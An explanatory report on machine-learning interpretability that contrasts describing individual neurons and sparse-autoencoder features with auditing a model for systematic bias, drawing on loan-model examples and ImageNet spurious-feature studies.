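# Auditing a model for systematic bias and explaining its individual features: how the two tasks differ

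## Two different questions about a trained network

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. In some of this work, a researcher picks one small part of the network and describes what makes it active. Other work examines behaviour over many inputs, for instance whether a model that screens loan applications treats people differently according to their religion. Researchers sometimes use the same tool for both. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) presents a system that takes requests in plain English, such as describing one numbered unit of an image model or finding the contexts in which a model fails to classify labradors. A researcher can describe the unit without checking whether the model's labels are right, whereas the labrador request is about those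 labels and can be answered without mentioning any unit.

Enough progress in explaining a network's components might also answer the question about its behaviour, but whether it does depends partly on definitions and partly on facts about real networks.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An image or a piece of text goes in as a list of numbers, each layer multiplies, adds and trims the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces the output, such as a class label, the next word, or a score for "approve". A neuron is one element of a layer, and the single number it produces for each input is its activation.

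Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though ideally each would stand for one. The most discussed explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). In this literature, a feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for some property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A layer with *m* neurons has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, so if the network represents more than *m* features in that layer, some of them have to overlap.

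Their smallest worked case shows why a network might put up with the overlap. Two independent features, each present with probability *p*, share a single number: the first pushes it up by 1 and the second pushes it down by 1. A reading rule that takes positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability *p*². If each feature turns up in one input out of a hundred, the rule fails once in ten thousand inputs and recovers about 99% of the variance in each feature. Rare properties can therefore share neurons cheaply, at the price that a person who looks at one neuron sees a jumble. (A jumbled neuron is not proof of superposition, though. Rotate a perfectly tidy two-neuron code by 45 degrees and both neurons respond to both features, with no overlap at all between the feature directions.)

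A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It takes the activity *h* of one layer and computes a much longer list *z*, then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*:

*z* = σ(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

The *W*s and *b*s are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that turns small or negative values into zero. Training favours an accurate reconstruction that uses few nonzero entries of *z*, so only a handful of its many thousands of entries are active on any one input. Each column of *W*dec is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of *z* is that feature's activation. The directions are only candidates because good test scores don't establish that they are real features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close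 to fully trained ones on several of the usual tests.

Much of what follows applies to both neurons and SAE features, so this report calls both "units". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the term for any part of a network that yields a single number and can have a meaning of its own.

### Spurious correlations

Networks learn whatever predicts the right answer in their training examples. A standard illustration is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so a model can score well in training by looking at the background and then misclassify a landbird photographed by a lake. The link between water and "waterbird" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes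 the correlation, which belongs to the data, from the shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Finding the correlation in a dataset therefore does not show whether the model uses it.

What counts as spurious also depends on what the model is for. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant evidence and the bird the distraction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that statisticians simply call a relationship spurious if it is not causal, but that machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. They discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to find a metal token. Technicians place the token on the patient before a chest X-ray, and its position varies slightly between hospitals. One could object that the token is irrelevant to the disease, that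 relying on it will fail at a new hospital, that no doctor would diagnose that way, or that patients could come to harm. Bell and Wang found all four kinds of objection in the research literature, and each calls for a somewhat different repair.

### Bias as a shift and bias as a wrong

"Bias" is similarly ambiguous. In its descriptive sense, it means a systematic shift. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with random error. Random error may distort any single result but balances out on average. In its normative sense, bias means unfairness, and measuring a shift cannot settle the judgement of whether it is unfair.

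Loans show how much the two questions can differ. A loan model is meant to treat applicants differently. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that turning down people with very low incomes is technically the same operation as turning people down by ethnicity. Society accepts or even requires the income rule but condemns the ethnic one.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, found many of the motivations vague, and argued that papers should state which behaviours do harm, to whom and why. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, deliberately leave that judgement out of their definition. They count any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, and leave it to a later audit to decide whether the shift is inappropriate. This descriptive sense of bias is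 better for a comparison with unit descriptions, because an experiment can establish it. The objection of Blodgett and colleagues still applies when somebody has to decide what to do about a measured shift.

### What each claim asserts

Write *a*ᵤ(*x*) for the activation of unit *u* on input *x*. A unit description is a short text from which a reader can predict *a*ᵤ(*x*). Oikarinen and colleagues put it as an approximation, in words, of the function that leads from the input to the unit's activation, so it has to cover the inputs that leave the unit quiet as well as those that excite it. They imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pets" describes it correctly, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" too broad. To score a description, an investigator needs the unit's activations on a set of inputs and nothing further along in the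 network. (Some researchers write descriptions of a unit's effect on the output instead. Those make a different claim.)

A bias claim concerns a population. Take *N* loan applications and make two versions of each, *x*⁺ with the attribute present and *x*⁻ with it absent, alike in every other respect. Let *M*(*x*) be 1 if the model approves and 0 if it rejects. The effect of the attribute is

Δ = *p*⁺ − *p*⁻

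where *p*⁺ is the share of the *x*⁺ versions that the model approves and *p*⁻ the share of the *x*⁻ versions. Using two versions of the same application matters here. A comparison of real applicants who mention religion with real applicants who do not would mix in every other difference between those groups, income included.

Only the applications on which the two decisions differ contribute to Δ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applications, adding the religious sentence changes 80 from rejected to approved and 30 from approved to rejected. Then Δ is (80 − 30)/1,000, or 5 percentage points. If 80 changed in each direction, Δ would be zero even though the sentence had changed 160 decisions, so a careful auditor reports both counts. Arcuschin and colleagues varied a sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 synthetic loan applications and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved the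 minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. A statistical test is needed to assess whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### Methods that stay outside and methods that go in

The formula for Δ doesn't refer to the model's internals, so anyone who can submit applications and read the decisions can estimate it. Black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, therefore suit this task. White-box methods also read or change the model's weights, its activations and the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover, that auditors bias the result by their choice of queries, and that a system can pass simple statistical tests for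 non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, on the grounds that an auditor can query a model repeatedly, which is hardly possible with a firm's human recruiters, and that the answers faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice.

White-box work relies mainly on two interventions, ablation and steering. In ablation, the investigator switches a unit off, usually by setting it to zero, and observes how the output changes. Steering replaces a layer's activity *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction and λ sets the strength. The direction can come from an SAE, or from subtracting the model's average activity on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set. Both interventions test whether a part of the network has a causal effect, which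 observing its activations alone cannot establish.

### Two invented loan models

Two hypothetical models approve or reject loans. Each computes a score, the approval logit *s*, and approves with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval.

Model A contains a unit whose activation is 1 when an application mentions religion and 0 otherwise, so the description "mentions religion" predicts it perfectly. But the unit's outgoing weights are all zero, so ablating it or steering its activation higher changes no decision. No other part of Model A responds to religion either, so both versions of every application get the same score, and Δ is exactly zero in any population. An auditor who reported religious bias because of this unit would be wrong.

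Model B has no such unit. Instead, twenty units become active when an application mentions religion, but the best short description of each is about something else. One is mostly active on charitable giving, another on community buildings, and another on weekend routines. Mentions of religion are rare in the text from which the descriptions came, so the descriptions leave them out, and a search of the unit labels for "religion" finds nothing. Each unit adds 0.02 to the approval logit when religion comes up. One unit alone would raise a 50% chance of approval to 50.5%, but all twenty together add 0.4 and raise it to about 60%.

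Testing Model B's units one at a time would not help much. Ablating one unit lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.38 and the chance of approval from 59.9% to 59.4%, a change an auditor could easily dismiss as noise. Ablating all twenty together returns the chance of approval to 50%.

The size of Δ in Model B also depends on who applies. The extra 0.4 adds ten percentage points to a borderline applicant's chance, less than four to that of someone at 88%, and a fraction of a point to that of someone at 99%. The same twenty units therefore produce a large measured bias in a pool of marginal applicants and a small one in a pool of wealthy ones. Even a perfect description of the units would not include who applies, so it could not determine Δ on its own.

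The example shows that neither answer implies the other. A model can have a perfectly described religion unit without being biased about religion, and it can be biased even when every unit is labeled and no label contains the word "religion". Similarly, a model with a Δ of zero may still have an unused religion unit, and a Δ of ten points does not show that a religion unit exists. Paired tests would give the same results on Model B as on a variant in which a single religion unit added the whole 0.4, although the variant would be far easier to repair.

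The proof rules out inferences from short feature labels, but not white-box methods in general. Someone who recorded Model B's activations on both versions of an application and knew the outgoing weights could add up the twenty contributions and get 0.4. The survey by Shi and colleagues ranks claims about a network's features by strength. The weakest claim is that the network's activity encodes a property. A stronger claim is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour, and the strongest is an account that predicts what the network would do under changes the account was not fitted to. Model A's religion unit meets only the weakest claim, because it encodes religion perfectly but intervening on it does not change the model's behaviour.

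### How close real networks come to either model

How often real models resemble A or B is an empirical question, but cases that partly resemble Model A do exist. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examined SAE features from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, taking 100 at random from each layer. Each feature received an input score, for how well the words it promotes match the words that activate it, and an output score, for how strongly turning it up makes the model produce the promoted words. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 tracked the word "primary" closely, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was five in a million. Steering with it at moderate strength had no noticeable effect, and at high strength it made the model say "school" over and over.

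This does not show that such a feature is idle. Arad and colleagues measured the output score on one neutral prompt, and only for words tied to the feature itself, so a feature with a score near zero could still feed later units that sway a loan decision. The "primary" feature did reach the output when pushed hard enough. Shi and colleagues review a theoretical result that makes idle information seem less unusual. Suitable random layers, with no training, already let a simple readout recover every "both X and Y" combination of their inputs, so a network may not use the information that a researcher can read from it. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour. Model A's unit is idle because it lacks a downstream connection.

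The evidence for Model B is weaker. Arad and colleagues note that one concept may be distributed across many neurons, and Shi and colleagues list cases in which an SAE splits one feature of the network into several. Neither observation shows that the pieces have unrelated labels or that together they produce a biased decision.

Ordinary models are also poor tests of an auditing method, because nobody knows beforehand which biases they have, and an audit that finds nothing may have missed something. Some researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known bias or hidden behaviour, so that they can check an audit's findings against what they trained in. But these models are less realistic. A planted bias might lie along one strong direction, while a bias from ordinary training data might be spread across many weak ones, so a method that finds the first could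 miss the second.

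## Describing single neurons and features in language models

Interpretability researchers used to describe neurons by hand. They collected the inputs that made a neuron most active and looked for what those inputs had in common, which is impractical for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in even a modest language model. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automate this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They released a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Bias was one of the reasons for the work. OpenAI wrote that it might be hard to detect from a model's outputs whether it uses biased heuristics or engages in deception, and that one simple approach was to first find out what its individual components do.

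Both models are long out of date, but the method is still used, and much of the later research is about whether its score measured the right thing.

### How the 2023 method worked

The team ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-4 read the excerpts on which a neuron was most active, along with the activations, and wrote a short description such as "years, specifically four-digit years". A separate instance of GPT-4, the simulator, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text.

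The score is the correlation between prediction and reality. If *a*ₜ is the true activation on token *t*, *s*ₜ the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* their averages, then

score = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*s*ₜ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² · Σ(*s*ₜ − *s̄*)²]

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Large activations affect the score most. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is 0.97, although the simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active.

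The choice of text also matters, because most neurons are inactive most of the time and a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly with random excerpts.

OpenAI reported that even with that help, the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a review written for a university class, gives an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger subject models. They improved slowly with stronger explainer models, but GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

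One experiment suggested that descriptions scored poorly partly because they were of single neurons. The team searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. The search alternated between writing a description of the current direction and adjusting the direction to fit the description better. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the original neurons. Some of that gain may be inflated because the search optimised the score itself, but the result pointed towards the SAE features that researchers soon studied instead of neurons.

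### Testing the best descriptions harder

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the descriptions of 300 neurons for two kinds of error. They chose the neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions seemed successful, with scores of at least 0.8. These made up the top 0.6% of the set.

A false positive occurs when the description covers a word but the neuron does not activate on it. To find false positives, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each into a sentence. A false negative occurs when the neuron activates on something the description leaves out. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and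 found over 95% of them valid.

The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active. The usual combined measure, F1, averaged 0.56, against zero for descriptions that the researchers had paired with neurons at random. One "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this group a higher GPT-4 score didn't even predict a better F1: the correlation was −0.1. (All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so there was little room for a strong correlation.)

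Huang and colleagues show how a bad description can get a perfect score. In their example, a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is wrong. The description is scored on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones, and the error can show up only if "2001" occurs in one of the random five. If a share *q* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵, or roughly 5*q* for small *q*. When *q* is one in a thousand, the faulty description goes undetected 99.5% of the time.

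Vague wording makes the errors hard to define. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". For example, pizza "and related food items" could include all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the value it had for "The year after 2000 is", and changing nothing else, should change the answer to 2001. Because a single neuron might have too little effect, they swapped the values of whole groups. They took the top few percent of neurons by GPT-4 score for a concept such as numbers, verbs or locations, increased the percentage step by step, and compared these groups with random groups of the same size.

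On most tasks, the groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions did no better than the random groups. They did better only for numbers, and even there it was far more effective to rank neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words in the test inputs, which is a much simpler method. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So the layer did contain hundreds of neurons that mattered when acting together, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. That looks more like the twenty weak units of the invented Model B than like a single "year" neuron, although GPT-2 XL is a small, old model and the tasks were simple.

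### Scoring SAE features

SAE features are active far less often than neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, report that a typical feature is active on less than 0.01% of relevant text. They therefore think a description should mainly distinguish the passages that activate the feature from those that don't, and that predicting the exact strength matters less. Their pipeline gives a language model 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each and asks it for a description, for about $200 per million features.

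They score the descriptions by detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, describes a test that uses, for each feature, activating passages from across the whole range of activation strengths and twenty random passages that do not activate it. A language model reads the description and a random mix of five passages, then picks out the ones that should activate the feature. Weak activations count as much as strong ones, which corrects the flaw in the four-token example above. In a companion test, fuzzing, individual tokens are marked and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. A description that names the right word but omits the necessary context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

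Detection also exposed a trade-off in writing the descriptions. If the model writing them sees only the strongest examples, its description is specific but doesn't fit the rest. If it sees examples from every level of activation, its description may be too broad to be informative. A feature with a low detection score can still have a clear effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one with a score of 0.6 whose inputs had no simple pattern, but when they increased its activation, the model produced words about reputation. For descriptions of a feature's effect on output, they proposed a separate score based on how well a reader of the altered output can recognise the described effect.

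*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that pipeline choices are the main source of variance in description scores, so a score of 0.8 from one laboratory and 0.7 from another may not be evidence that the first laboratory's features are clearer.

A description based on a feature's activating examples can look excellent even when the feature doesn't activate on other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They left out the written description because, with it, a failure could come from either the feature or the description. They collected 15 activating snippets per feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

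The researchers sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that occurred often enough and still responded to shortened snippets. Most did well when tested on new texts. But of the 1,347 features with a standard interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were at fault, people compared some of the failed texts with the original examples, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

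Six percent is probably too low an estimate for the whole SAE, because the filter removed nearly four features in five and, as Tian and colleagues note, may favour simple ones. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider. One known cause is absorption. When an SAE has both a "math" feature and an "algebra" feature, training can favour keeping the "math" feature inactive whenever the "algebra" feature is active. In a bias audit, ablating a "religion" feature that misses half of all mentions of religion would leave that half untouched, so the test would understate any effect religion has.

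### Plausible descriptions of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently active brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a worse version of this problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

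Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. The network read 300 sentences from film reviews, and several components of its activity had statistically significant correlations with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on that activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. Cases are harder when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. SAEs are an example. Researchers have trained them on random transformers and obtained apparently interpretable features, with description scores surprisingly close to those for a trained model.

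This problem differs from the one Shi and colleagues report with barely trained autoencoders, because here the language model itself is random. A random network still receives real words, which is likely one reason its features can be described accurately. A direction in its activity may respond mostly to one word or to a group of similar words. An accurate description of that pattern gives no reason to think that the network learned the concept or uses it.

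*The Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, report its uncertainty, and run the same pipeline on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If descriptions score 0.75 on average for the trained model and 0.70 for the random one, only the difference of 0.05 can count as evidence of learning. Randomising a single block of layers, or using a half-trained copy of the model, gives a more specific comparison. When the paper applied such a test to classifiers trained on internal activity, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially.

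Random controls don't solve a deeper problem that the paper raises, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Causal experiments have this problem too, because networks often have redundant pathways. When a researcher switches off one unit, another may take over its function, so the first unit looks useless even though it normally performs that function.

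### Asking another model to read the activity

Some newer tools take the whole activation vector at one position in a text and describe it in plain English, without using a fixed list of units. Each description is a claim about that position in that input, such as "the model thinks the user is a child", whereas a unit description is meant to hold across inputs.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer any question about such vectors. The oracle is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and at each placeholder the researchers add the vector *v* to the oracle's own early-layer activity *h*, scaled to the same length:

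*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracle learns to use the vector it receives by training on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model was given, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the largest group, the oracle has to give the words just before or after the point the vector came from.

In that last exercise, an oracle may learn to reconstruct the nearby text and then answer from it, as any competent reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore warns that good answers alone cannot show that such a tool has faithfully analysed the internal activity.

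One way to check is to ask for something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then took the activity from a prompt that contained only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%. The models under study could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly, so the oracles recovered some real information and missed most of it. They also guess freely, since nothing in their training teaches them to express doubt. (Karvonen and colleagues tried them as auditing tools too, on models with planted secrets.)

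Independent tests were less favourable. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4% of answers about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. One experiment used 54 short, neutral phrases that a model had written both when given a complete maths problem and when the problem lacked a necessary fact. Because the words were identical, the oracle could only tell the two situations apart from the model's internal state. It gave the same verdict in both situations for 53 of the 54 phrases. However, an oracle did detect when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, even though the steering was too weak to show in the text. It seems that oracles can read some internal states, but a user has little way of knowing which.

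*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) modestly reduced vagueness and hallucination by changing the training data, partly by using text written by the studied model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to describe the studied model's activity without seeing the question and another to answer from that description, so a person can at least inspect the text the answer is based on.

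Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, come with a built-in test. One model turns an activity vector *h* into a few short paragraphs, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. If *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector and *h̄* the average one, the quality of the reconstruction is

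1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where E means the average over many vectors. Zero is no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. It is tempting to conclude that the text must be largely true, since so much of the vector can be recovered from it.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder's explanations are accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally starts from another model's sensible guesses about what the activity contains, but the experimenters used deliberate nonsense instead. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible at the end of training. Most of the reconstruction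 may come from the last paragraph of the explanation, which usually quotes the final word of the input correctly. Anthropic's larger systems do better, especially on broad themes, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report many false details and advise readers to look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

Their causal test is more persuasive. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the text's rabbit references to mouse references, converted both versions back into vectors, and steered the model along the difference. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Unlike a reconstruction score, this test ties the content of the explanation to what the model did next, at least for one couplet.

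### What a good score establishes

A high score for a unit description supports predictions about that one unit, on the kind of text used in the test. The accuracy of those predictions also depends on the mix of passages. Suppose a reader using the description accepts 95% of the passages that activate a feature and 1% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of the accepted passages are correct. In ordinary text, the feature might be active in only one passage out of 10,000, or 100 in a million. The reader would accept 95 of those 100 along with 9,999 others, so fewer than 1% of the accepted passages would be correct. Changing the kind of text can make a description even less reliable. For example, some feature descriptions fail on medical notes.

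The correlation score also doesn't measure how much the unit affects the model's output. Bills and colleagues proposed a causal score that does, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, a distance written *D*ₛ. *D*ₘ is the distance when the neuron is fixed at its average value instead. The score is 1 − *D*ₛ/*D*ₘ, with both distances averaged over many texts. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation score because the causal score took a lot of compute.

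But the size of the neuron's effect cancels out of the ratio. A neuron with *D*ₘ = 0.1 and *D*ₛ = 0.02 scores 0.8, and so does one with *D*ₘ = 0.0001 and *D*ₛ = 0.00002, although the first moves the output a thousand times as far. For the religion unit of the invented Model A, both distances are zero, so the ratio is undefined, even though the unit's description has a perfect correlation score of 1. An auditor who wants to know how much a unit contributes to a loan decision has to measure the change in the decision itself, on the applications in question.

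## Labelling neurons to find spurious features in ImageNet classifiers

In the last layer of an image classifier, a researcher can calculate how much each unit contributes to the output without running an experiment. Several teams have combined this calculation with unit labels to produce something close to a bias audit. They worked mostly on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "otter" and "seat belt".

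Such a classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest one. If *r*ⱼ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *j* in the next-to-last layer on image *x*, the score for a class is

*s*(*x*) = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ(*x*)

where each class has its own constant *b* and its own weight *w*ⱼ for each neuron. Neuron *j* therefore adds exactly *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ(*x*) to the score. If the religion unit of the invented Model A sat in this layer, its zero weights would show at a glance that it was idle. Earlier in a network there is no such shortcut, because a unit's effect depends on everything the later layers do with it.

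### Choosing and judging the neurons

ResNet-50, an image network, has 2,048 neurons in its next-to-last layer, so there are about two million pairs of a class and a neuron. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) kept only the five most important neurons for each class. To calculate a neuron's importance, they averaged its activation over the training images that the network assigned to the class, then multiplied the average by the neuron's weight for that class. A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 has an importance of 0.6, so it ranks above a neuron with an average activation of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5, whose importance is 0.2.

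An earlier method looked for neurons whose activity correlated with misclassified images. Singla and Feizi avoided this approach because a model that relies on the background to classify every image correctly makes no mistakes that could reveal that reliance.

The neurons came from an adversarially trained network, one trained on images with small changes designed to make it fail. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five images from a given class that activated it most, heatmaps of the region responsible, and altered copies in which an algorithm had exaggerated whatever the neuron responds to. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers then judged whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object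 or the background. The neuron counted as "core" for that class if most workers chose the main object, and as "spurious" if most chose either of the other answers.

The workers judged 1,160 neurons, five for each of 232 classes, and labelled 160 of them spurious. These belonged to 93 classes, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, so judging more neurons per class would probably have turned up more. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious neurons out of 5,000, in 357 classes.

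Whether a neuron is spurious depends on the class. Neuron 595, for example, responds to flowers, which makes it core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". A perfect description of the neuron would be the same for both classes. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class, so an auditor can't tell whether a neuron is spurious from its description alone.

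### Testing whether a model relies on the feature

A "spurious" label only makes a neuron a suspect. To test the suspects, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of a class that activated a neuron most and added random noise where the heatmap was bright:

*x*′ = *x* + σ*mz*

Here *z* is the noise, *m* is the heatmap's value at each pixel, from 0 to 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They set σ to 0.25, at which a person can still easily recognise the picture. They ran the test on a standard ResNet-50, not on the adversarially trained network that had supplied the neurons.

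This model had an accuracy of 95.4% on the class "drake" (male duck). Noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points, while noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5. The model evidently identified drakes largely by their surroundings, which its high accuracy alone did not show. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient, since it can compare the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one. Averaged over classes, noise on core regions and noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy by about the same amount in each of the four standard models in the study.

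The noise test resembles a paired test, but adding noise to the water around a duck still leaves the duck on water, and it makes the image unlike anything in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues add that the results depend on the amount of noise, and that comparisons between models are unfair because some were trained on noisy images.

They used unaltered photographs instead, and ranked the images of each class by how strongly the spurious cues appear in them. An image's "spuriosity" is the average, over the *n* neurons marked spurious for its class, of

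(*r*ᵢ(*x*) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron *i* over that class. With two spurious neurons, an image that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 0.5 above it on the other scores 1. High-ranking otters are in water and low-ranking ones are on land. The "spurious gap" is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranking validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on average when the cues were missing, by 10 to 30 points.

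This average is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap for any single class is very uncertain. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on both kinds of otter image. With ten images of each kind, the measured gap has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/10), or 18 points. Averaged over 357 classes, the standard error falls to about one point. The comparison is also unpaired, so otters on land may be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to water, such as their pose or distance from the camera.

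The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes. It was most negative for "car wheel", where the models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on images with a strong spurious cue. The cue is the body of a car, which is also evidence for the many classes of car. Some of these errors are faults in the dataset. For example, "car" is arguably a correct answer for a photograph of a whole car labelled "car wheel". In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranking images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranking ones.

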